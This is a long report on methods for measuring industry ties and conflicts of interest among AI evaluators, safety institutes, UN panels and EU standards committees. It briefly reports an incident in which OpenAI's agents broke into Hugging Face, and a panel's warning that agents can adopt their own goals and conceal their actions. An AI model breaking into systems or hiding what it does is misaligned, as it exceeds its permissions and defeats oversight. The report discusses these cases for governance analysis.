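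Access to unreleased models is even more valuable, because only their developers can supply it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Most evaluators get less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. A measure that counted access only as a conflict of interest would therefore give the worst scores to some of the most thorough evaluators.

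Access matters for independence mainly because the company can take it away. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called its first tests of this kind informal and said it didn't yet have formal arrangements and commitments on access. An informal arrangement is presumably easier to end after an embarrassing report. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often companies invite evaluators back after critical and favourable reports. They would need many more published evaluations than exist now and have to allow for evaluators who choose not to return.

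A company also gives time when its staff mentor researchers on fellowships such as MATS. A mentor may choose the research question as well as guide the work. The best available record is the fellowship's public list of mentors, although the length of the list is a poor guide to how much time each mentor gave.

### The dispute over the AI Evaluator Forum

These questions became a public argument in late 2026, when developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on the terms, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, according to its *Governance* page. The forum calls for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. At a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them,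 or make any reward depend on what they find. The forum also asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after unflattering results. It asks evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, but the letter's minimum conditions don't mention donors who own shares in the companies.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed ties in social media research, thinks this leaves out the main problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) maps how money and staff connect the forum's members to AI companies. He finds that billionaires invest in the companies and fund charities, that the charities start evaluators, and that staff move among all of them. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, formerly advised OpenAI on policy and then worked at Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. Bak-Coleman asks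 how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" stood between them and the evaluators.

The map documents many ties but can't show how strong they are. A line on it might represent 1% of an evaluator's budget or 90%. Bak-Coleman says the map isn't exhaustive and that he relied heavily on AI to build it, though he links each connection to a source. The map also has no comparison group. Any small profession will look tightly connected, so it would help to know whether AI evaluators have more former company staff than, say, financial auditors do.

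He also cites METR's own test for conflicts of interest, in which staff write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman extends this test to donors, which seems fair, since readers may care about both staff and donor conflicts. But METR has an interest in the answer, and researchers could easily ask real outsiders. They could give the same report to two random groups of readers, tell only one group about a donor's shares, and compare how much each trusts the findings. This would measure how independent an evaluator looks, which Bak-Coleman considers important in itself, but not whether its findings are correct.

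People involved in the forum responded by sending Bak-Coleman AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations that it published in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check asks only whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, whereas journals such as *PNAS* also ask about recent years. When METR assessed Anthropic shortly before the company went public, one evaluator was discussing a job there, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The checklist failed to catch this conflict, but METR doesn't seem to have hidden it, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's published disclosures for the case. He also complains that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't address an evaluator's hope of being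 invited back.

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models.

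Bass goes much further, claiming that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" because its funders depend on Anthropic stock. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But the list is incomplete, and it includes pooled funds such as Longview's without naming their donors. METR may therefore have an indirect tie to Anthropic, but that would be much weaker than being on its payroll.

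The best evidence of the evaluators' independence is that they publish findings companies won't like. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised the report's reasoning and its use of a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about risk. METR assessed the company again in November, so the criticism doesn't seem to have ended the relationship. This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic. It doesn't rule out a milder effect on which problems METR looks for or how strongly it words its reports, since a few critical reports would be compatible with a slant in the rest.

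Many of these philanthropic donors give because they believe advanced AI is dangerous, so an evaluator that wants to please them might overstate a risk instead of playing it down. A tobacco company had an obvious interest in a favourable study, but a donor who owns Anthropic shares and fears what Anthropic is building may not have a clear preference, so the tie alone doesn't predict the direction of any bias.

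### Rules for counting an indirect tie

The simplest rule limits the number of steps between the developer and the researcher. A grant from Google counts as one step, and a grant from a foundation that a Google shareholder gives to counts as two. Without a limit, almost everyone has a tie to a developer, since the pension funds and endowments behind most universities hold shares in Microsoft or Google's parent company. Transluce's policy avoids part of this problem by defining "direct equity" to exclude shares held through diversified funds. A two-step limit with the same exclusion would count large personal holdings but not index funds.

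Counting only the steps between a developer and a recipient gives small and large donations the same weight, so the measure also needs the share of the recipient's budget. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its budget from a foundation that has half its assets in one developer's stock. The evaluator's exposure to that stock is then 30%. If the stock lost half its value and the foundation cut all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose 15% of its budget. If one critical report lowered the share price by 1%, it would lose only 0.3%. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to soften a report just to protect its funder's portfolio. Fear of offending a particular donor, or of losing access to the next model, is a more plausible reason.

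It also matters whether the donor still gains from the company's success. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer removes most of the donor's personal gain, and the critics should give that more weight than they do. But the charity's ability to make grants still depends on the share price until it sells the shares, so a study should record the transfer and the sale separately.

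A fourth rule is based on whether a company can withdraw its support. An endowment already paid out gives the donor less power than an annual grant of the same size, and a contract that guarantees access for two years gives the company less power than a monthly invitation. Of the four rules, this one is the closest to what people usually mean by dependence. It is also the hardest to apply, because evaluators and companies rarely publish their contracts.

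### One evaluator under different rules

Transluce publishes enough about its income to test some of these rules on a real organisation. In 2025 it received no money directly from AI developers, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings. Transluce has a policy of refusing any funding that would give a funder editorial control.

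| Rule for a tie | Tie to Anthropic | Tie to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Any money directly from the developer | No | No |
| Any money from the developer or its current employees | Yes | Yes |
| At least 10% of revenue from those sources | Yes | No |
| Donors who still gain from the company's success | Probably | Probably |
| Access or computing that the company can withdraw | Depends on the evaluation | Depends on the evaluation |

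Transluce is independent of both companies under the first rule and tied to both under the second. Under the third, it is tied to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, though lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% would tie it to OpenAI too. Applying the fourth rule requires more information than Transluce provides. Employees gain from their company's success through their jobs and usually their shares, but some may have sold those shares before giving. The published percentages also don't show how many people gave. If one Anthropic employee gave the whole 32%, losing that donor could hurt Transluce far more than losing any one of a hundred small donors.

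Transluce's definition of an employee covers only people who worked for the developer when they donated. Someone who left Anthropic in October and donated shares in December wouldn't count. After Anthropic's listing, many donors may be former employees giving shares, so a rule based on shareholdings would be more reliable than one based on employment.

The choice of rule can also change how evaluators compare. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks companies to pay a fair market price for evaluations but takes no grants or investments from them. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, asks for reimbursement of its costs on some projects and accepts no funding on others. Under the first rule, Apollo has ties to its clients, while METR and Transluce have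 none. Under the second, Transluce has ties too. If free tokens and privileged access count, METR also has a tie.

Paid contracts are visible, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small evaluators can become financially dependent on the companies they assess. No single yes-or-no rule handles all these arrangements well, so a study should publish the percentage of each organization's income that comes from each developer, from its current and former staff, and from charities with large holdings in it. It should also list any access the developer can withdraw. Readers could then apply their own stricter or looser rules.

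## Measuring links between AI developers and government safety institutes

Taxpayers fund government safety institutes, so an institute can criticise a developer without losing a donor. But it needs staff who understand advanced models, many of whom work for developers, and it needs access to the models themselves. Its main links to developers are therefore staff who move between the two and the model access that developers grant, neither of which appears in its budget.

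### Staff who come from developers or leave for them

Measuring staff movement starts with a career history for everyone who has worked at the institute. Public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn list most of the jobs, official appointment notices give dates for senior staff, and papers show roughly where their authors worked at the time of publication. But some people delete their profiles when they take security work, notices rarely cover junior staff, and a paper may appear a year after its author changed jobs. It's therefore best to record a source for each job and look for a second.

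A researcher can then calculate the share of staff who came from a developer, the share of leavers who joined one, and the time between the two jobs. The easy approach is to look up the people on the current staff list, but that misses everyone who has left. Suppose an institute has employed 150 people, and 50 of them have gone:

| | Current staff | Former staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 50 | 150 |
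| Came from a developer | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Left for a developer | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Either or both | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The current staff list would show that 20% of people at the institute came from a developer. The share is higher, at 27%, among all 150 people the institute ever hired, because recruits from developers left sooner than their colleagues. The list also can't show that 40% of those who left joined a developer, or that a third of the 150 worked for one either before or after their time at the institute.

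Even the 40% figure depends on tracing everyone who left. If the researcher could trace only 40 of the 50 leavers, and 20 of those had joined developers, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. People who left in the last few months belong in a separate group, since many won't have started their next job.

The time between jobs matters because someone who leaves an institute in March and starts at a developer in April probably discussed the new job while still testing that developer's models. Public profiles often give only years, so a profile that shows someone leaving in 2025 and starting in 2026 could mean a gap of one month or almost two years.

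The closest precedent is a study of American drug reviewers by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, published in the BMJ in 2016. They traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies, which is 58% of those who left and 27% of all 55 reviewers. Bien and Prasad didn't test whether the reviewers who later joined industry had judged its drugs more favorably.

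Researchers could repeat this study for AI now, taking names from the institutes' papers and reports. They would also need a comparison group, and people who left university AI labs in the same years would be a reasonable one. Most new AI PhDs in North America go into industry, so a high share of institute leavers joining companies may only show where the jobs are.

### What the leaders' careers show

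The institutes' leaders have the best-documented careers, and these show why a study has to cover jobs held both before and after working at an institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), came from the White House. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. A study that checked only where she worked before the institute would find no tie to a developer.

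Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the US institute, and he recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. His OpenAI job counts as a tie before government under any rule, but his board seat counts as a tie afterwards only if the study treats the foundation as part of the developer.

Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) identifies Henry de Zoete as one of the institute's directors. He, by contrast, was previously a political adviser.

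Leung's latest change of roles would be hard to record correctly in most databases. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that she would give up two full-time posts, as the institute's technology chief and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She would become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Software that allows only one employer per person might record her as having left government for a university. The announcement also doesn't mention OpenAI, so a researcher who relied on official notices would miss her link to the company.

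We can't estimate the share of either institute's staff who have ties from these five people, because they are the ones whose careers journalists write about. The UK's AI Security Institute advertises that it has over 100 technical staff, including "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it doesn't give the number of alumni, so the share can't be calculated from its figures either. There may be no public count of either institute's full staff by previous employer, though the institutes could publish one without naming anybody.

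A high share also doesn't show whether movement between developers and institutes does any harm. A former OpenAI researcher may go easy on old colleagues or may know where to look for faults. Someone who hopes for a job at a developer might soften a report or write a tough one to show their skill. The useful test is to compare how the same evaluators treat different companies' models. If former OpenAI staff find fewer faults in OpenAI's models than their colleagues do, but the same number in Google's, their old tie is a more likely explanation than general leniency. This test would require the institutes to record who worked on each evaluation and share those records with researchers.

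### Access agreements and joint papers

Developers usually give institutes access to models through written agreements. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind under a memorandum of understanding, a type of document that usually isn't legally binding.

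The number of agreements is a poor measure of dependence. One agreement might cover a few days of testing through the same interface that customers use, while another might let government staff remove a model's safeguards and read its private reasoning. A researcher should therefore record which models each agreement covers, when access starts, how extensive it is, whether the company can review findings before publication, and how either side can end the arrangement. Terms that aren't public are better recorded as "unknown" than as "no".

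Joint papers are easier to count, using the same methods as for university papers, but their share depends heavily on whose total output they are divided by. Suppose an institute has published 50 papers, 10 of them with Google DeepMind, and DeepMind has published 1,000. The joint papers are 20% of the institute's output and 1% of DeepMind's. The partnership matters far more to the institute, which might find it harder to leave.

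### Company money in the Alignment Project

The UK institute also gives grants, partly with money from companies. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the programme had £27 million from government, industry and charities and was funding 60 projects.

OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, or 21% of the total. Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners, so AI developers' full share is presumably higher, but calculating it would require knowing how much each of them gave. Any donated computing time would need to be listed separately.

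A grantee of the project might receive OpenAI's money without ever dealing with OpenAI. The project awarded LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, up to £697,756 over 21 months. If every grant contained the same proportion of OpenAI's money, about £145,000 of the maximum award would come from OpenAI.

The more important question is whether the companies can influence which research gets funded. A donor that can't choose grantees could still affect the programme's priorities. Kahl raises a similar concern about Bengio, who sits on the project's expert advisory board. Answering a question in the House of Lords, the government said the board has no role in choosing individual grants. That removes the most obvious conflict, but the board's job is still to guide the programme's direction. The government also didn't answer the part of the question about which interests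 members had declared and when they had to step aside.

The project published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board. Members therefore had no influence on that call unless the institute consulted them beforehand, and Kahl says it is still unknown whether it did. He stresses that these are questions for the institution, not accusations against Bengio.

A careful study would also check when each company committed its money and whether the list of research priorities changed afterwards. If OpenAI joined after the priorities were published, it could hardly have written them, although the institute might have chosen topics it expected donors to like. Comparing the first call with later ones would at least show whether the topics moved towards the newer donors' research.

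### Testing models without the power to demand them

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The committee praises the institute's work but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release. It also doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when the government's assessment of a model is worse than their own.

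Developers give the institute early access to their models voluntarily, so they have some power over it even if they never use it. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA has seen its evidence, so a critical review costs the company money without hurting the reviewer. An AI developer can release a model in Britain whether or not the institute has tested it. If the institute annoys a developer, it may lose early access to the next model, which would make it much less useful to the government.

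The institute has still published unwelcome findings. In May 2024 it reported that every model it had tested for resistance to basic jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) was highly vulnerable to them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. These findings are good evidence against the strong claim that an institute relying on companies' goodwill can't criticise them.

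These findings are weaker evidence against milder effects of industry influence. The May 2024 results used code names for the models, so no developer had to answer for its score. Researchers should therefore count findings that name a company separately from those that don't.

The results the institute leaves out also matter. Suppose it tests 30 models and finds serious faults in 12, or 40%. If it publishes ten reports and four describe serious faults, the published share matches the true one. If only two do, serious faults are underreported. Outsiders can't make this comparison without a list of every test, including the unpublished ones. The institute could publish such a list after a delay, without the results, to avoid helping attackers.

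Researchers could also test whether companies punish criticism. For each new model, they could record how many days before release the institute got access, then compare the figures before and after a critical report. If one developer's lead time fell from 20 days to 8 while other developers' stayed at about 15, that would suggest retaliation. Steady access would be harder to interpret, because companies might tolerate criticism or the institute might avoid criticism they would punish.

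Anyone running this test would have to account for an interruption in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Researchers using a database that recorded only the interruption could easily mistake it for retaliation by a company, when the request came from another government. Companies control the models, but their own governments can pressure them, and a British law compelling access might not have prevented a clash with the US government.

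### Conflict rules for international panels

Governments also rely on panels of outside experts, whose members usually keep their other jobs. The best known is the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio has chaired. Kahl notes that the chair had authority over the report's scope and choice of writers and senior advisers, so his interests matter more than those of an ordinary contributor. The British government announced in April 2025 that Mila, which Bengio founded, would supply staff for the report under a £720,000 contract, with no other bidders. The law required officials to assess conflicts of interest first. They confirmed they had, but a minister didn't agree to publish even a summary of the assessment.

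The report labels references that come mostly from company authors, which helps readers weigh its evidence. The label doesn't cover the report's writers, who chose the references. To judge their independence, a reader would need to see what interests the writers declared and whether any of them had to stay out of a particular chapter.

Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair a separate 40-member United Nations panel. During negotiations over the panel's rules, a June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), requires disclosure both at nomination and throughout a member's term, but it omits the draft's explicit reference to "potential and perceived" conflicts.

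The resolution also allows no more than two members from any one employer. This caps a single company at 5% of the panel but does not cap the industry, since ten members from five companies would comply. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. That 10% is a minimum for industry ties of all kinds, because it leaves out past jobs, grants, shares and joint papers. A researcher could add these by building a career history for each member, starting from the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. This might take a few weeks for 40 people.

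Commentators disagree about whether the UN manages these interests well. Kahl cites the panel as a good example, because officials assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on steps such as recusal where necessary. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the panel for publishing no members' declarations with its first report. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money originally came from a technology fortune) but didn't disclose the amounts or conditions of their donations. Both accounts can be right, because officials may have handled every conflict properly without giving the public a way to check.

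Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. They favour a searchable database for AI. This would also be more useful for measurement, since researchers could compare declarations with outside records, as they do with payments to doctors. Tucker and colleagues disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the UN's AI panel.

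The dispute intensified on 25 September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The report rests on one outlet's investigation, so it deserves some caution until another outlet confirms it. The alleged ties are also indirect, running through donors rather than the companies. The UN's procedure allows people with declared interests to serve, so acknowledging a conflict is not the same as admitting bias.

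Four days earlier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), with a harsh assessment of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It said that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A panel biased towards OpenAI is unlikely to have published this. But some of the donors may worry about these same dangers, so the brief is better evidence against a bias towards the company than against a bias towards the donors' view of AI.

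Tucker and colleagues raise a version of that second concern. They argue that the panel's first report gave far more space to advanced AI and catastrophe than to the harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of its most prominent members. They object that nobody explained how the panel chose its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the panel's membership. They don't doubt the prominent members' integrity.

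Conflicts can also come from sources other than companies. According to a UN summary of the vote to appoint the panel, Ukraine objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing his reported management role at a leading state-owned bank. A study that covered only ties to AI developers would code him as independent.

### Counting indirect ties on drug committees

The FDA's advisory committees offer a tested method for measuring the kind of tie alleged at the UN. These committees advise on whether to approve new drugs. Most members are scientists, but each meeting normally includes one representative of patients and one of consumers, who often help to run patient groups that take drug company money. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022:

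1. They took the representatives' names from meeting rosters and transcripts.
2. They searched online for patient groups and medical research foundations in which each person had a leading or regularly active role that year.
3. They looked up each organisation's drug company donors in its annual reports and on its website.
4. They marked a meeting as having a tie if a representative's organisation had received drug company money in the same year.

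Donor ties were found at 38% of meetings. At 10.7% of meetings, the donor made the drug under review. Many of the affiliations were not mentioned at the meetings, and even a representative who named her patient group didn't have to name its donors.

An earlier study found such ties in only 9% of representatives' appearances. Kanter and Mankowitz suggest that their figure is higher because they included more organisations and roles. Part of the gap, though, arises because they counted meetings, each of which has two representatives and counts as tied if either one has a tie. Patient representatives had ties at 25.8% of meetings and consumer representatives at 17.4%, an average of about 22% of appearances. This average is more comparable with the earlier 9%, and is still more than double it.

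The 38% is probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation had no drug company donors in any year for which they couldn't find a donor list. An AI study would do better to keep a separate category for unknown donors, so that organisations don't look independent just because they keep their donors secret.

The rest of the method would transfer easily to the UN panel. A researcher would list the organisations each member leads, such as LawZero for Bengio and the news site Rappler for Ressa, and look up each organisation's donors year by year. The researcher would also need to check which donors hold shares in AI developers.

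On the FDA's disclosure form, members are supposed to report links like these under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention organisations. A form for AI panels could avoid this problem by asking members which organisations they help to run and who funds them.

### Whether ties change the advice

Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties affected anyone's vote. Kanter had tested that for committee members generally in a 2014 study, published under the name Genevieve Pham-Kanter. It covered nearly 1,400 members who voted between 1997 and 2011 and separated those with a financial interest only in the drug's maker from those who also had interests in its competitors.

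| Member's financial interests | Odds ratio for a vote in the maker's favour, compared with no ties |
|---|---|
| In the drug's maker only | 1.49 |
| In the maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) |
| On an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 |

If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean that about 60% of members tied only to its maker did. Among members who sat on the maker's advisory board and no competitor's, the share would be about 83%. A study that grouped together everyone with an industry tie would have mixed members who leaned towards the maker with members who showed no clear lean, and might have missed the effect.

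The best-connected AI researchers often have ties to several developers. Someone who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have no reason to favour either one's model, but those ties would offset each other only in judgements about a particular company. The two developers may well agree on whether governments should require outside testing, and someone with ties to both could be more inclined to share their view. A study should therefore record which developers each tie involves and whether those developers disagree on the question at issue.

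Other research on medical advice suggests modest effects. A 2020 systematic review in the BMJ pooled studies that compared advice from people with and without conflicts of interest. In clinical guidelines, favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there was a conflict (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69), a figure that *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* also reports. In advisory committee reports, they were 1.20 times as likely (0.99 to 1.45). Both intervals include 1, so neither result rules out no effect, but a difference close to the sevenfold one in reviews of passive smoking looks very unlikely.

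Members with and without ties will both vote for a good drug, so comparing their votes works best when both groups judge the same evidence. When the evidence differs, researchers need to record how strong it was. In *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, a study of meetings on gastrointestinal drugs, Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021) collected data on each drug's main trials as well as on the voters' interests.

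AI panels don't yet produce the data for a study like Pham-Kanter's. FDA committee members vote one by one on a specific product, while the UN panel publishes a joint text with a note that no member endorses every point. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish disagreements for the sake of scientific honesty. If it also recorded who disagreed, researchers could check whether members with ties to a developer tended to take the same side.

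Until then, the best substitute would be an experiment in which researchers give the same evaluation report to experts with and without ties to a developer, randomly vary the developer's name, and ask whether the model is safe to release. If experts with ties to OpenAI were more lenient only when the report carried OpenAI's name, the quality of the evidence couldn't explain the difference. The report would have to describe an unfamiliar model, since many of these experts would recognise a real one.

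## Measuring company participation in AI standards committees

Unlike the UN's AI panel, the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act doesn't publish its members' names, even though its work will have legal effect. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that manage employees or run critical infrastructure, to control risks, check their data and allow for human oversight, but it leaves much of the detail to standards. For example, any risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify how much risk that is.

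Most providers will assess their own systems, and meeting a harmonised standard is the easiest way to show that they comply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that no earlier law had used harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights. Deciding how much bias to tolerate in a hiring system is partly a political judgement, so it matters who sits on the committees that write the standards.

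### How a European AI standard is made

A standard passes through five stages:

1. The European Commission requests it. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of Europe's national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. It revised the request in 2025.
2. A working group drafts it. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, has five working groups. National bodies appoint the experts, but in a working group the experts speak for themselves and their employers.
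3. The public comments. Anyone can respond to the finished draft through a national standards body.
4. The national bodies vote. Each one first agrees its position in a committee of its own members, called a mirror committee.
5. The Commission checks the text. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then do products that meet the standard gain the presumption of complying with the law.

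Companies have the most opportunity to shape a standard while the working group is drafting it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told the Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can offer it as the first draft, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company will have to change. The company can then comment on later drafts and join the mirror committee in every country where it has an office.

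Companies have no formal role in the European Commission's final check of standards. For earlier standards, the Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21. The Commission says it will rely on its own officials for AI standards.

### Four measures and the records they need

Researchers can measure company participation in at least four ways. The table lists them from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest.

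| Measure | Records needed | What outsiders can see for JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every member's employer, and the clients of consultants | What members post about themselves |
| Leadership posts | Names and employers of chairs, editors and heads of delegation | Some of the names |
| Comments submitted and accepted | Each comment, its author and the committee's decision | No official records |
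| Company wording that survives | Company proposals and every successive draft | The draft for public comment and the final text, but not the proposals |

Committee membership shows only that a company had the chance to influence a standard. Finding the company's proposed wording in the published standard is much stronger evidence that it did, although the committee might have chosen the same words without the company's help.

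CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rules block most of this work. Their internal regulations say that working documents shouldn't leave the bodies involved, and their code of conduct commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The fuller version of the code in the Commission's reply applies this rule to information that isn't in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with consent. The Observatory's quotation omits these limits, which makes the rule sound like a complete ban. Even so, outsiders can't read the minutes, and one participant from a non-profit told the Observatory that the rules were too broad to allow any discussion of who was on the committee.

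In practice, the CEN and CENELEC system is much easier to join than to observe, although the two bodies describe it as open, transparent, consensus-based and inclusive (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that anyone interested can register with a national body and ask to take part, which gives them access to the minutes and the list of members. A researcher could get the records this way, but would then have to keep them confidential. Access can also be slow, and one non-profit participant waited nine months for documents.

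### The Observatory's count

Because it had no official list, the Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It included people who mentioned the committee on their own profiles and people whom others clearly described as involved, then added a few from sources such as conference biographies. This produced 143 names.

The Commission says JTC 21 has more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least 57. The last column of the table gives the possible range for each group's share if the committee had exactly 200 members. The low figure is the share if none of the missing 57 belong to the group, and the high figure is the share if they all do.

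| Group | People found | Share of the 143 | Possible share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% | 27% to 56% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% | 12% to 41% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% | 12% to 40% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% | 7% to 35% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% | 15% to 43% |
| Companies and consultancies together | 78 | 55% | 39% to 68% |

The extremes are very unlikely, since they require all the missing people to be of one kind, but a smaller imbalance could easily distort the estimate. Suppose 100 of the 200 members worked for companies or consultancies and 100 didn't. If the search found 78 of the first group and 65 of the second, it would return exactly the Observatory's figures, and a true share of 50% would look like 55%.

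Consultants have more to gain than civil servants from mentioning a seat on JTC 21 online, because it can win them business. The Observatory doesn't account for this, and says it sees no reason to think that some kinds of members are more likely than others to mention the committee. It does disclose the other limits of its list, including that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership, and several of its sources thought the list looked accurate.

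The 55% figure also depends on treating consultants as company representatives. The Observatory's sources suggest that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, and consultants don't have to say publicly who pays them. But some consultants may work for governments or small firms. Companies' true share of the 143 could therefore be from 38%, if no consultant represented a company, to 55%, if they all did.

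The count is weaker evidence about the largest technology companies. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's press release for the report, puts American companies at almost a quarter of the 54 corporate representatives, although it also says that "US tech giants dominate". American companies had about 13 representatives, or 9% of everyone identified, the same share as civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee.

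### A survey that seems to disagree

In its January 2025 response, the Commission accepted that most participants came from industry and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

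Both claims could be true if the questionnaire counted self-employed consultants as independents. In the Observatory's data, 89 of the 143 people (62%) didn't work directly for a company. The committee's membership may also have changed during 2025, or the respondents may not have been typical, since members who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the results are on CEN and CENELEC's closed platform and the Commission's reply gives no response rate.

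CEN and CENELEC could largely work out how many committee experts are employed by companies without naming anybody. Their membership list records each expert's national body but not their employer. It also includes contact details, and most work email addresses show where someone works. Staff could sort the addresses by type of organisation and publish the totals, though they would still have to ask consultants about their clients.

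### National votes and repeated voices

Even an accurate membership count wouldn't show how much voting power companies have, because the national bodies vote and the experts don't. A researcher also needs to know who sits on the national bodies' mirror committees. The Observatory obtained membership information for three countries and found that people representing corporate interests made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

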